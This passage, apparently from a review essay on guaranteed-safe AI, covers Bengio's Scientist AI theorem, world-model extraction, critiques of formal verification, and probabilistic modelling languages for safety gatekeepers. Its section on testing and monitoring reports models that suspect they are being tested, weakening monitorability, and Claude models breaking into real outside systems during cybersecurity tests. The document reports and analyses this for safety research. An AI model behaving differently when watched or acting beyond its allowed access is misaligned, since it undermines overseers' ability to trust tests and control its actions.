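Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its use behind the gatekeeper would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than an agreed amount. They sort all possible Predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. Their main theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band among randomly initialised networks. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. The proof is short. After training, the share in every band is at most C × R, so the average over the bands is too. The theorem is useful only if C and R are both small enough, and the paper gives informal arguments that they are.

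The argument for a small R is that serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. For example, a chatbot might have to make an error at each of 100 safety-critical turns with each of 100 users before it caused severe psychological harm on a large scale. If one Predictor in a hundred made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. Independence is doubtful here, because one false belief about which advice is harmless could cause thousands of errors at once.

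They argue that C should be small because nothing in training rewards a Predictor for causing harm. Training might still favour dangerous Predictors by accident. Neither C nor R can be calculated in practice. Testers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not prove it.

The theorem also measures danger by the posterior, so a Predictor that matches the posterior perfectly can still underestimate the flood risk if the data contain too little about blocked inlets. The gatekeeper uses the Predictor's probability of harm averaged over theories, rather than the probability under the most cautious plausible theory. In the pump example the average was 0.0014, which would pass a limit of 0.002. Bengio and colleagues recommend safety margins for errors in the network's estimates, but the 2026 theorem gives no bound on the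 true risk.

A further assumption is that withholding an answer is safe. This is reasonable for a chatbot, but a gatekeeper that withheld permission to run the pumps would flood the site, so it would need a safe default action. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built around the Predictor.

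### What people could still inspect

People could read the training records, the program that determines when to call the Predictor and what to release, and the gatekeeper's criteria. They could also read the Explainer's statements about a particular question, with the probability the Predictor assigns to each. Fornasiere and colleagues call these "interpretable fragments of a world model". Nobody could read the Predictor's weights or a complete list of its theories, so the system would fall short of the fully audited models at level 3 of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale.

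An engineer who asked about flooding might see statements about the power supply, the pumps and the weather. If the Explainer's output left out the inlet, the engineer could ask about it, but would have to think of it first. The same is true of the seven-line program, but those seven lines are the whole model, so an engineer who has read them knows every factor in it, while the Predictor may rely on something that no explanation includes.

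Bengio and colleagues accept that the network could contain knowledge that is never expressed in words. They expect false explanations to be penalized, because the probabilities of the stated reasons have to be consistent with each other and affect the final answer. This favors consistent explanations, but two consistent explanations can leave out different things.

### Why capable agents contain world models

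*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in simple environments, developers cannot avoid world models by training an agent directly on its tasks if the agent has long-term goals. The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, in which fixed probabilities determine what each action leads to. The agent must be able to pursue sequences of up to n subgoals, with a chance of success at least 1 − f times the best possible chance.

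An observer can work out the environment's probabilities from the choices of such an agent. The observer offers goals that can be reached in either of two incompatible ways and notes which way the agent takes. A competent agent tends to take the more promising one, so each choice reveals something about the odds. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the estimate will be wrong by at most

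√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − f)))

The error shrinks as the agent handles longer sequences. The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that some of these agents can act perfectly without their choices revealing any of the probabilities.

They also tested a simplified version of the method on an environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem, even though the agents violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals.

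This strengthens Dalrymple and colleagues' argument that an AI able to carry out complicated plans would need an accurate world model. But the guarantee is weak for rare hazards. If a power cut has probability 0.001 and the agent has a failure rate of 10 per cent on sequences of 101 subgoals, the error bound is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. The agent would have to master sequences of almost 9,000 subgoals to lower the bound to 0.0005. Richens and colleagues note that agents need not learn about improbable events, which are often the ones that matter most for safety.

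The extracted model isn't readable either. The method returns a table with a probability for every combination of state, action and next state. The table for the small test environment already has 2,000 entries, and a site described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states. The table contains no general rules. It also doesn't determine what causes what among simultaneous events, so it could show that both pumps tend to stop together without showing why. Someone would still have to turn the numbers into something like the seven-line program. The theorem also covers only fully visible environments, and it doesn't establish that the agent uses the model to plan.

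### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that a powerful predictor would stay free of goals. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the system would have the same kinds of alignment failure as an agent, and that the method falls short in both theory and practice. A commenter on the forum's page for *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, an earlier description of the Scientist AI, says that a strong enough hypothesis generator would probably form hypotheses about itself. It could then behave as if it had lasting goals wherever its world model did not match reality, even if it had no hidden goals.

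In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on how to find out what a network knows, Bengio replied that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small fraction of all possible predictors, so training is unlikely to produce one by accident. He also said that such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. This repeats the argument for a small R, which remains a conjecture until someone can estimate R for a realistic network.

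Predictions can also change what they predict. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause the failure, so a predictor rewarded when its published forecasts came true could learn to make them come true. LawZero would instead train the Predictor on hypothetical questions, such as how probable the failure would be if the published answer were 30 per cent. Outcomes after publication would never feed back into the same training run. If several answers would each be accurate once published, an audited program outside the Predictor would choose between them. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to these questions remains an open problem.

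A more practical objection is that companies want agents, not systems that only answer questions. In a 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Bengio agreed and said that earlier presentations had put too much weight on safe question-answering. He said that in the short term, a predictor without goals could improve the monitors that companies already place around agents they do not trust. The Predictor would then have to judge the plans of an agent that may be looking for the Predictor's mistakes, and the 2026 safety argument does not cover hostile queries.

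## The case against building safety on explicit models

Dalrymple and Bengio accept that a guarantee is only as good as the theories of the world behind it. Their critics doubt that anyone will have good enough theories in time. Some point to the physics and biology a verifier would need, and others to the poor record of hand-written knowledge in AI. AI developers rely on testing and monitoring, which need no formal world model.

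### Proofs about software and landings on Mars

Dickson (2024) begins *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* by pointing out that no drone today comes with a proof that it cannot crash, nor any DNA synthesiser with a proof that it cannot make smallpox. Such proofs would be worth a lot of money, so Dickson argues that we should already know of several if they were remotely practical.

Dickson argues that a proof only shows what follows from a set of written rules. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a tool called PropCheck to prove that bugs in the landing software would not make it fail. The proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes about a fifth of the failure risk to software. At those rates, perfect software would cut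 the chance of failure only from 50 to 40 per cent.

Self-driving cars are a closer comparison, because they use machine learning and people's lives depend on them. Developers use formal methods to check the cars' onboard models, but no car comes with a guarantee that it will not crash. Dickson concludes that we can expect at most guarantees about rough approximations of physical behaviour over short periods.

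Dickson also takes the proponents to be promising a failure rate of zero, which is unfair to Dalrymple and colleagues because their specifications can allow a small probability of harm, like the pump room's 0.002 floods per day. But even with a rigorous calculation, the flood risk of 0.0011 is still an estimate, because it depends on a figure for power cuts that someone estimated from records. Dickson says the same of structural engineering, where models of physical forces give useful estimates of when a bridge will fail but no guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues chose bridges as their example of success. The two sides largely agree about what bridge engineers can do and disagree about whether it would be enough for AI. Dickson has good reason to doubt it, because a powerful AI, unlike a river, might search for the errors in a model.

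### Bodies, brains and chatbots

Many of the most serious threats from AI involve people, who are much harder to model than pumps. Dickson argues that for a verifier to determine precisely whether a new virus would harm humans, it would have to simulate the virus inside a human body for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a cell of two billion atoms, one of the simplest that can live. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

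In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares the demand for explicit world models to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists do not even know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

A simulation also needs correct initial conditions. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping a fragment of human brain about a millionth the size of the whole. The map took years of work and 1.4 petabytes of storage, so mapping a whole brain at the same resolution would take more than a million petabytes. Dickson complains that Dalrymple and colleagues mention this problem only in a footnote.

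A verifier checking a chatbot's answer could not determine whose mind to model, because someone could post the answer online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger. The verifier would also need a definition of misinformation that covers a genuine photograph shown in a misleading context.

A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that the proposal was only for machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and that nobody proposed simulating whole bodies. This is a fair objection, since a synthesiser could check each order against a list of dangerous sequences without any model of the human body. However, a list of known pathogens would not stop a new one, and new viruses are the threat that Dickson expects AI to make worse. Restricting the machine to sequences that biologists already know to be harmless would be much safer, but it would also rule out a lot of legitimate research.

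Even a perfect proof would apply only to the machine it describes, so a buyer would have to confirm that the actual machine matches the description, with the same wiring and no hidden backdoor. For a chatbot on a distant server, the buyer could not check this at all. Dickson therefore expects that guarantees would require continuous physical inspection, which AI companies would be unlikely to accept. Tegmark and Omohundro's tamper-detecting hardware is meant to reduce this burden, but someone would still have to inspect it.

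Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, and it has, as Claude's work on 123 software libraries showed. But Dickson doubted that AI would produce the necessary models. Experts have already spent millions of hours on physics and biology without producing them, and an AI at the level of a human expert would only add more hours of the same kind. The scale of Claude's proofs makes it less plausible that AI will only do the work of additional experts, but it is weak evidence that AI can model a human body.

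### The bitter lesson

Another objection comes from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues that in 70 years of research, general methods that make use of more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin.

Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling price of computation. Researchers usually work as if the amount of computation they have will stay the same, in which case building in human knowledge is almost the only way to improve a system. But within a few years they have far more computation, and a simpler method that can use it overtakes the hand-built one. In chess, programs that searched through huge numbers of moves defeated programs designed around human understanding of the game. Sutton finds the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

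A world model that experts write line by line seems likely to fall behind the AI systems it is meant to make safe. More capable systems can take more kinds of action, and the model has to cover the consequences of all of them. More computation improves the AI but does not help the experts write faster. Something similar happened in Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, where ARIA cancelled its award for specialised machine learning because general models were improving so quickly.

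The lesson is about which methods perform best, though, and a gatekeeper does not have to outperform the AI it checks. Neural networks play chess better than people, but a referee still needs the rules. Verification also benefits from more computation, since much of it is a search for a proof or a counterexample. The lesson is mainly an argument against writing the model by hand, and that argument would be much weaker if AI could write the model too.

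Hatfield-Dodds applies a similar argument to companies. He likes the idea of using AI to write formally verified software, but says that doing this instead of building generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. A company that confined its AI to what its experts had modelled would probably lose customers to one that did not.

### Cyc

Cyc is the largest test of whether people can write down enough knowledge by hand. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 to give computers common sense in the form of logical statements. The examples in Lenat (1995) include that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Books rarely state such facts because readers already know them.

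Lenat expected that once Cyc had enough of this knowledge, it would learn the rest by reading and running its own experiments. In 1986 he estimated that it would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice that. Liu (2025) reports in *Obituary for Cyc* that the project eventually took 2,000 person-years and $200 million and produced about 30 million assertions. Lenat's higher estimate of the labour was about right, but Cyc did not begin to learn by itself as he had predicted, even with more than a hundred times as many entries as his minimum. Liu finds no evidence that it ever achieved general intelligence, and adds that the company's secrecy made matters worse.

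Exceptions were one reason for the growth. Afflictor's *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut* quotes the writer David Auerbach, who uses the example that cats have four legs. Some cats have lost a leg, so the rule needs an exception, and such exceptions multiplied the work. When Cyc had about five million assertions, Lenat said it would need 100 million to reason like a person.

Cyc did find some narrower uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc flagged a possible case of insider trading. It had learned from an organisational chart that two people once sat next to each other, and it applied a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. Anyone can read and dispute this rule, which is the advantage Dalrymple and colleagues want from a world model. Stephen Wolfram's sympathetic account, *Remembering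 Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World with Logic* (2023), calls the project "a magnificent experiment", but Wolfram never managed to use Cyc himself.

The failure is strong evidence against writing down all of common sense by hand, but weaker evidence against modelling a pump room. Lenat wanted the knowledge base to become intelligent, so it had to cover almost everything, whereas a gatekeeper's model has to cover only what could cause the specified harm. Probabilities also help with exceptions. For example, a ProbLog rule could give each cat a 99 per cent chance of having four legs, without listing the reasons a cat might have fewer.

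This shortcut is less useful for safety, which often depends on the exceptions. In the pump room, one exception, the power cut, causes most floods. The more freedom an AI has to act in the world, the closer its gatekeeper's model comes to needing the breadth that Lenat wanted.

### Safety without a world model

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how developers argue for safety without an explicit world model. It discusses misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, in ordinary prose. It claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in many of the remaining cases. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, tests, and experiments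 with deliberately bad training. The report also claims that the company has considered enough of the ways in which harm could happen. Dalrymple and colleagues would point out that this is an assumption about the world, but there is no formal model in which to check it.

The evaluation organisation METR examined this argument in October. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. The reviewers gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring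 was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal report.

Limited capability becomes a weaker reason for confidence with every new model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November, with much greater access to company data, and again judged catastrophic risk to be low. But it concluded that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

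Tests are also becoming harder to interpret because models can suspect that they are being tested. In March, METR (2026) made this its main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test.

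Test awareness could greatly weaken the statistical evidence from testing. If testers see no unsafe action in 3,000 runs, they can normally be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about one in 1,000. But if the model's reasoning includes the possibility of a test in 96 per cent of those runs, only the remaining 120 show how it behaves when its reasoning does not. With 120 runs, testers can be equally confident only that the rate is below about one in 40. The model may well behave the same way in both cases, but the other 2,880 runs cannot establish that.

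Monitoring models while people use them can catch problems that tests missed. Typically, one AI model reads another's actions and written reasoning, and raises an alarm or blocks an action. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many of these techniques are new and that researchers do not understand their limits well. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had anticipated.

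Four incidents at Anthropic show both the reach and the weakness of this approach. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed the fourth because it accidentally left out a set of transcripts with internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as serious.

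Searching 481 million transcripts doesn't require a written theory of the world, and the method works for any task that leaves a record. But the search took place after the break-ins. A gatekeeper might have prevented them, but only if its world model allowed for a faulty configuration. If the model had included the testers' belief that the test computers had no internet access, the verifier would have approved the tests. This is an example of Dickson's question about whether the machine described in a proof matches the real one, which applies to both approaches.

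The weaknesses of testing and monitoring are a reason to want a better approach, but they are not evidence that explicit world models would be one.

### Disagreements that evidence can decide

Part of the dispute is about how much risk people should accept and how much profit companies would give up for safety. Evidence about the models cannot settle that part, but much of the rest depends on facts.

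| Question | What sceptics expect | What a gatekeeper would need |
|---|---|---|
| Can the languages express the danger? | The worst threats involve bodies, minds and societies that nobody can describe formally | A language that can describe changing objects, quantities and uncertain probabilities |
| Can a computer work out the risk? | Each uncertain fact doubles the number of possible worlds, so realistic models take too long | An answer with a known margin of error before the AI has to act |
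| Can a verifier check an AI over many steps? | Guarantees hold only for short periods | A limit on risk that lasts until the next check or until a backup takes over |
| Can a computer learn the model from data? | Records contain too few examples of rare disasters and their causes | Rules that include the causes, as well as accurate probabilities |
| Can AI write the model? | AI will speed up proofs long before it can supply the models | AI-written models that are at least as accurate as those of experts |
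| Can people audit the model? | Readers will miss errors and omissions among thousands of rules | Auditors who reliably notice a false or missing line |
| Does the model fit the world? | A limit proved in the model will fail in practice | Real systems whose failure rates stay within the calculated limits |

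## Can these languages express what a safety check needs?

The seven-line pump program describes two named pumps on a single day, and every fact in it is either true or false. A gatekeeper for a capable AI would need a richer model. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a world model that covers every future effect of the AI that matters to the specification, and that overestimates the danger where it cannot be exact. Even for the pump room, the model would have to cover many effects.

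| The model must describe | Pump-room example |
|---|---|
| Objects and relations | Which pumps run on which electricity supply |
| Unknown objects | Leaks that nobody has found yet |
| Continuous quantities | The water level in centimetres |
| Time | Whether the site stays dry for the next 30 days |
| Cause and effect | Whether switching a pump off would cause a flood |
| Human behaviour | Whether the operator switches the pump back on |
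| Uncertainty that no single probability captures | A new electricity supplier with no records |

Each row of the table already has a language that can handle it, but it is much harder to handle all the rows in one language and still calculate an upper limit on the risk.

### Languages with a fixed list of objects

The simplest of the main families, probabilistic relational models, are Bayesian networks written with variables for objects:

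```
Fails(p) ~ Bernoulli(0.01)
```

This line gives every pump p a 0.01 probability of failing. The modeller lists the pumps and their electricity supplies, and the computer builds the network, whose arrows can represent cause and effect.

A safety check depends on those arrows. If an engineer finds pump A down, a power cut may be the cause, so the chance that pump B is also down is about 10 per cent. Switching pump A off doesn't make a power cut any more likely, so if an AI does that, the chance that pump B is down stays at 1.1 per cent. A verifier that confused the two cases would get pump B's chance of being down wrong by a factor of about nine.

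The arrows may not form a loop, however, which rules out a model of two neighbouring sites that can each flood the other. Markov logic has no arrows and so no such restriction, and it accepts any formula of first-order logic:

```
3.0  PowerCut => Down(p)
```

But a model without arrows is a poor choice for a gatekeeper because it does not represent the difference between finding a pump off and switching it off. The meaning of the weight of 3 also changes with the number of pumps.

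ProbLog rules have a direction and can still form loops:

```
flood(X) :- next_to(X, Y), flood(Y).
```

Under this rule, a site floods if the site next to it does. Two neighbours cannot flood solely because of each other, since only what follows from the facts is true in a logic program. Cozman and Mauá (2017) explain in *On the Semantics and Complexity of Probabilistic Logic Programs* that a program with loops still defines exactly one distribution if no loop passes through a "not".

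ProbLog's separation of random facts from rules also helps answer what would have happened if the AI had acted differently. A verifier can keep the outcomes of the random facts fixed, change the AI's action and apply the rules again. With pump A out for service, the site floods with probability 0.01099. Worlds where it would have flooded even without the service make up 0.0011 of that, and the service is responsible for the remaining 0.0099. Ammann wants specifications that can take this form, as an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

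All three languages need a complete list of objects in advance. Russell's survey, *Unifying Logic and Probability*, points out that such a list is rarely available. In 2002 the search engine CiteSeer listed more than 120 different books by Russell and Peter Norvig, because it failed to match differently worded citations of the same book. Similarly, two damp patches in the pump room may come from one leak or two.

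### Unknown objects

Milch, Marthi and colleagues (2005), in *BLOG*, introduced a language in which the number of objects is itself uncertain. One of the examples in Milch (2007), in *Introduction to BLOG Syntax*, is an urn with an unknown number of balls:

```
#Ball ~ Poisson[6]();
```

The line specifies a Poisson distribution with a mean of six for the number of balls. After a few draws, the computer can calculate the probability of each number of balls and the probability that two draws produced the same ball. Milch and colleagues proved that every BLOG model that meets certain conditions ruling out circular dependence defines exactly one distribution. The number of objects can vary from world to world without an upper limit. Even small models produce many worlds. One of Russell's examples, with at most three earthquake regions and at most four houses in each, has 317,680,374.

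BLOG can also describe change over time. In Milch's model of an airspace, an unknown number of aircraft move from one time step to the next, and each may or may not produce a blip on a radar screen. Some blips are false alarms. An operator can ask where each aircraft is going and whether the radar has missed any. The software supports continuous quantities such as position and speed, but Milch's mathematical results cover only models without them.

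Adding the line `#Leak ~ Poisson[0.0005]();` to the pump-room model would allow for leaks that nobody has found. If any leak is enough to flood the site, the daily risk rises from 0.0011 to about 0.0016. A BLOG model can leave the number of leaks open, but it cannot allow for a kind of hazard that nobody thought to include.

### Programs that may never stop

The most expressive family consists of probabilistic programs, which are ordinary code with random choices:

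```
while raining(): level += normal(2, 0.5)
```

Each pass through this loop adds about two centimetres to the water level, and the loop ends when the rain stops. The program defines a probability distribution over its possible runs. A user asks a question by fixing part of the run and querying another part. In Russell's example, a program rolls three dice and the user fixes their sum at 13. The second die is even in 12 of the 21 runs with that sum, so the probability that it is even is 4/7.

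A probabilistic program can include anything a computer can simulate, so the main obstacle in the sceptics' hardest cases is a lack of knowledge, not the language. For example, biologists could write a probabilistic program about a virus in a human body, but they do not know enough to make it accurate.

This freedom makes the code harder to read. In BLOG, an expression such as `fails(a)` has a single value in each possible world. In a probabilistic program, every call to `fails(a)` may make a new random choice, so pump A can be working on one line and broken on the next. Programmers can prevent this by storing the first result, but an auditor has to check that they did.

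A more serious problem is that ordinary code can run forever. Suppose a verifier follows every branch of a program for longer and longer and adds up the probabilities of the runs that have ended in a flood. The sum is always a lower limit on the risk, and if the true risk is above 0.002, the sum will eventually exceed 0.002. But a safety specification needs an upper limit, and to confirm that the risk is below 0.002, the verifier would have to determine what the unfinished runs will do. *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (2015) proves that both problems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves them for every program, and that upper limits are the harder of the two.

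A verifier can avoid this problem by counting every unfinished run as a flood. For example, if a program keeps trying to restart a pump and each try works nine times in ten, only one run in a thousand is unfinished after three tries. This gives an upper limit on the risk that is always valid, but it approaches the true risk only if the program is certain to stop eventually. No algorithm can decide that for every program either. Modellers can also ban open-ended loops, which ensures that every program stops but makes the language somewhat less expressive.

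### Frequencies and degrees of belief

Even in a suitable language, a specification can be ambiguous. A limit of 0.002 on the daily flood probability could refer to frequency, meaning that over many years no more than two days in a thousand have a flood. It could also refer to degree of belief, meaning that the engineers, given what they know, should be no more than 0.2 per cent confident of a flood tomorrow.

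Joseph Halpern, who later co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave precise meanings to frequency and degree of belief in *An Analysis of First-Order Logics of Probability* (full version 1990). A frequency is a proportion of the objects in one world. A degree of belief is a probability spread over many possible worlds. Halpern interprets the statement that a particular bird, Tweety, flies with probability above 0.9 as a degree of belief.

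Halpern's logics can also combine frequencies with degrees of belief. *Probabilities of the third type* (Weitkämper, 2022) gives the example of a chance of at least 10 per cent that more than 60 per cent of people will have fallen ill by the end of the year. Here 60 per cent is a frequency and 10 per cent is a degree of belief. These logics can express more, but Halpern showed that in general no system of axioms can prove every valid statement in them.

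The same site can pass under one reading and fail under the other. Suppose the engineers think the daily probability of a power cut is either 0.0005 or 0.003, with equal likelihood. The flood frequency is then either 0.0006 or 0.0031. Their degree of belief in a flood tomorrow is the average, 0.00185, which is inside the limit. But there is an even chance that the actual frequency is more than one and a half times the limit. A company with a thousand such sites, all with the same unknown rate, would average either 0.6 or 3.1 floods a day.

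A specification can avoid the ambiguity by using both kinds of probability. It might require 95 per cent confidence that the long-run flood frequency is at most 0.002. The site would clearly fail, since the engineers are only 50 per cent confident of that.

Weitkämper notes that the great majority of SRL languages assign probabilities only to possible worlds. These languages can include an unknown frequency as another uncertain quantity, but rules that depend on a proportion, such as closing schools once 1 per cent of people are infected, need care. If a rule uses the number of people instead of the proportion, its predictions can become badly wrong as the population grows. In one of Weitkämper's examples, a rule correctly predicts that one person in ten in a group of 100 has some property. Applied to a group of 1,000 with the same proportions, the rule gives each person a probability of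 less than one in a billion of having it.

### A range instead of a number

Someone with no records from a new electricity supplier may have no good reason to call the two rates equally likely. This is Knightian uncertainty, for which no single probability can be justified. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) illustrates it with an urn of 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportion. Drawing red has a probability of one third, but drawing green could have any probability from zero to two thirds.

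Their language has ordinary random choices and choices with unknown probabilities. The new supplier takes one line:

```
power_cut <- interval @"supply" 0.0005 0.003
```

The probability of a power cut, c, now lies between 0.0005 and 0.003, and the program does not specify where in that range. The site floods with probability c + (1 − c) × 0.0001. This rises with c, so the verifier only has to check the two ends of the range, which give flood probabilities of 0.0006 and 0.0031. A gatekeeper that must keep the risk below 0.002 in every case will refuse, even though the average of these two probabilities is below that limit.

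To change the result, the engineers would need to show that c is at most 0.0019, which would take about 1,600 days without a power cut for 95 per cent confidence. Some unknowns, however, do not make the answer less precise. Liell-Cock and Staton give the example of the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, and the game-show host opens another to reveal a goat and offers the contestant a chance to switch. If the first choice was right, the host can open either of the other doors, and the host's preference between them is unknown. Switching still wins with probability exactly 2/3, whatever that preference is.

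The name `"supply"` in the code shows when two cases share the same unknown. Suppose an AI proposes to run pump B faster, which would raise its failure probability from 0.01 to 0.02, and the specification allows an increase in flood risk of at most 0.0005 over doing nothing. The electricity supply is the same whether or not the plan goes ahead. If both cases use the same name, the increase is about 0.0001 for every value of c, and the plan passes. If they use separate names, the verifier also has to consider a bad supply with the plan and a good supply without it, so the increase could be as much as 0.0026 and the gatekeeper would refuse a reasonable plan. The earlier *Compositional imprecise probability* (2024) explains that separating two linked unknowns allows outcomes that were impossible before.

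Liell-Cock and Staton's exact method tries every combination of extreme values, so each further unknown doubles the work. Their quicker method always gives a valid range but does not always account for shared names. In one example it gave a range from −5 to 5 where the exact answer was 0. A gatekeeper that used it would be safe but sometimes far too cautious. The prototype also handles only choices between a finite number of options, so it could not describe a continuous water level. Cozman and Mauá mention an earlier logic language, by Steffen Michels and colleagues, that combines sets of probabilities with continuous variables.

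### What people might do

A logic program can also express Dalrymple and colleagues' idea of listing what people might do and requiring the plan to be safe in every case. Two rules leave open whether the operator remembers to switch pump A back on after a service:

```
forgets :- not remembers.
remembers :- not forgets.
```

The operator either forgets or remembers, and nothing in the program determines which. ProbLog normally requires each combination of basic facts to lead to exactly one world, but these rules lead to two. Thomas Lukasiewicz proposed a way to interpret such programs, which Cozman and Mauá call the credal semantics. Under this semantics, the program represents every distribution that fits its stated probabilities, so each query has a lower and an upper probability. If forgetting leaves pump A off for the day, the flood probability is between 0.0011 and 0.011, and the gatekeeper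 has to use the upper figure.

Other interpretations are less suitable for a safety check. In an example from Cozman and Mauá, a person has insomnia with probability 0.3 and in that case works. Without insomnia, the person either sleeps or works. Under the credal semantics, the probability of sleep can be anywhere from 0 to 0.7. A rival approach gives a probability of 0.7 that the answer is undefined, so a gatekeeper has nothing to compare with its limit. The language P-log would divide the 0.7 evenly and put the probability of sleep at 0.35, a precise figure with no evidence behind it. Cozman and Mauá called it unfortunate that no one had adopted the credal semantics since Lukasiewicz introduced it.

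An open choice between forgetting and remembering is very cautious. If, according to records, the operator forgets at most 5 per cent of the time, the worst case falls to 0.0016, which is within the limit. The plan would pass at any forgetting rate up to about 9 per cent. A model of a person can therefore be useful without predicting what the person will do, as long as someone can justify an upper limit on how often the person makes the mistakes that matter.

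But the 5 per cent has to hold on the days when pump B fails. If it is only an average over all days, the operator could forget every time B fails, since that happens on only about 1 per cent of days, and the risk would be back at 0.011. An emergency that stops pump B might well distract the operator. In Liell-Cock and Staton's language, an unknown probability is the same whether or not pump B fails, unless the modeller writes a separate unknown for each case. The credal semantics allows the open choice to differ from one world to another, so it includes an operator who forgets whenever pump B fails. That makes the credal semantics the safer default for a gatekeeper, particularly if the AI can influence the operator.

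### ARIA's common language

Engineers already use different languages for continuous physics, random processes and machines that switch between modes. The theory strand of Britain's Safeguarded AI programme aims to develop a common foundation for defining and combining these languages. Ammann argues that choosing any existing language would limit what the programme can model. The foundation should therefore work for finite, continuous and infinite systems. It should describe behaviour that is fixed, random or left open, with both ordinary and Knightian uncertainty. It should also cover specifications about time and counterfactuals, as well as certificates and the neural networks that a verifier has to check.

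Ammann compares the most ambitious version to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the basis of the database language SQL. But Codd's relational algebra is useful partly because it is limited enough that every query is certain to finish. A foundation general enough for every kind of model cannot ensure this, so its users would have to work in restricted parts of it whenever they need a guarantee.

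The intended result is a single definition of the languages, about as long as a doctoral dissertation. Ammann's programme lists 22 theory projects, 15 active and seven closed. Although the definition was still a goal in May 2026, separate results have appeared. One is Liell-Cock and Staton's language, which ARIA helped to fund and which comes as a free library of about 1,200 lines. Another is an April 2026 paper by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead one of the projects, on how to combine Lyapunov functions for the parts of a system into one for the whole. A Lyapunov function is a quantity, such as stored energy, that keeps falling as a system settles, and finding one certifies that the system is stable.

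These results help people combine models they already have. For subjects such as epidemics, the climate and the economy, where even the causes are uncertain, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Checking consistency would be useful to scientists but is not enough for a gatekeeper, because a pump model can be consistent and still leave out power cuts.

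## What does inference cost?

A gatekeeper has to know the risk before the AI acts. The pump program has three uncertain facts, so a computer can check all eight possible worlds one by one. With 100 uncertain facts there are about 10³⁰ worlds, and checking a billion per second would take 40 trillion years. Sceptics therefore doubt that a verifier could handle a realistic model. But good software uses a model's structure to skip most of its worlds, so the computation can be easy for a model with thousands of facts and infeasible for a much smaller one.

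### Why exact answers are hard

The software first combines the grounded rules into a single logical formula. The pump room floods exactly when this formula is true:

```
power_cut or (fails(a) and fails(b))
```

The risk is then the total probability of the worlds where the formula is true, which the table of possible worlds gave as 0.0010999. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt, 2024) calls such a total a weighted model count. The weights are each fact's probabilities of being true and of being false. Computing a conditional probability takes two counts. Questions about Bayesian networks also reduce to weighted model counting, so results about how hard the counting is apply to most of SRL.

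Exact inference is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary formula. Suppose a program could quickly calculate the probability that any given formula is true. For a formula with n facts, we could give each fact a probability of 0.5. All worlds would then have the same weight, so multiplying the program's answer by 2ⁿ would give the number of worlds where the formula is true.

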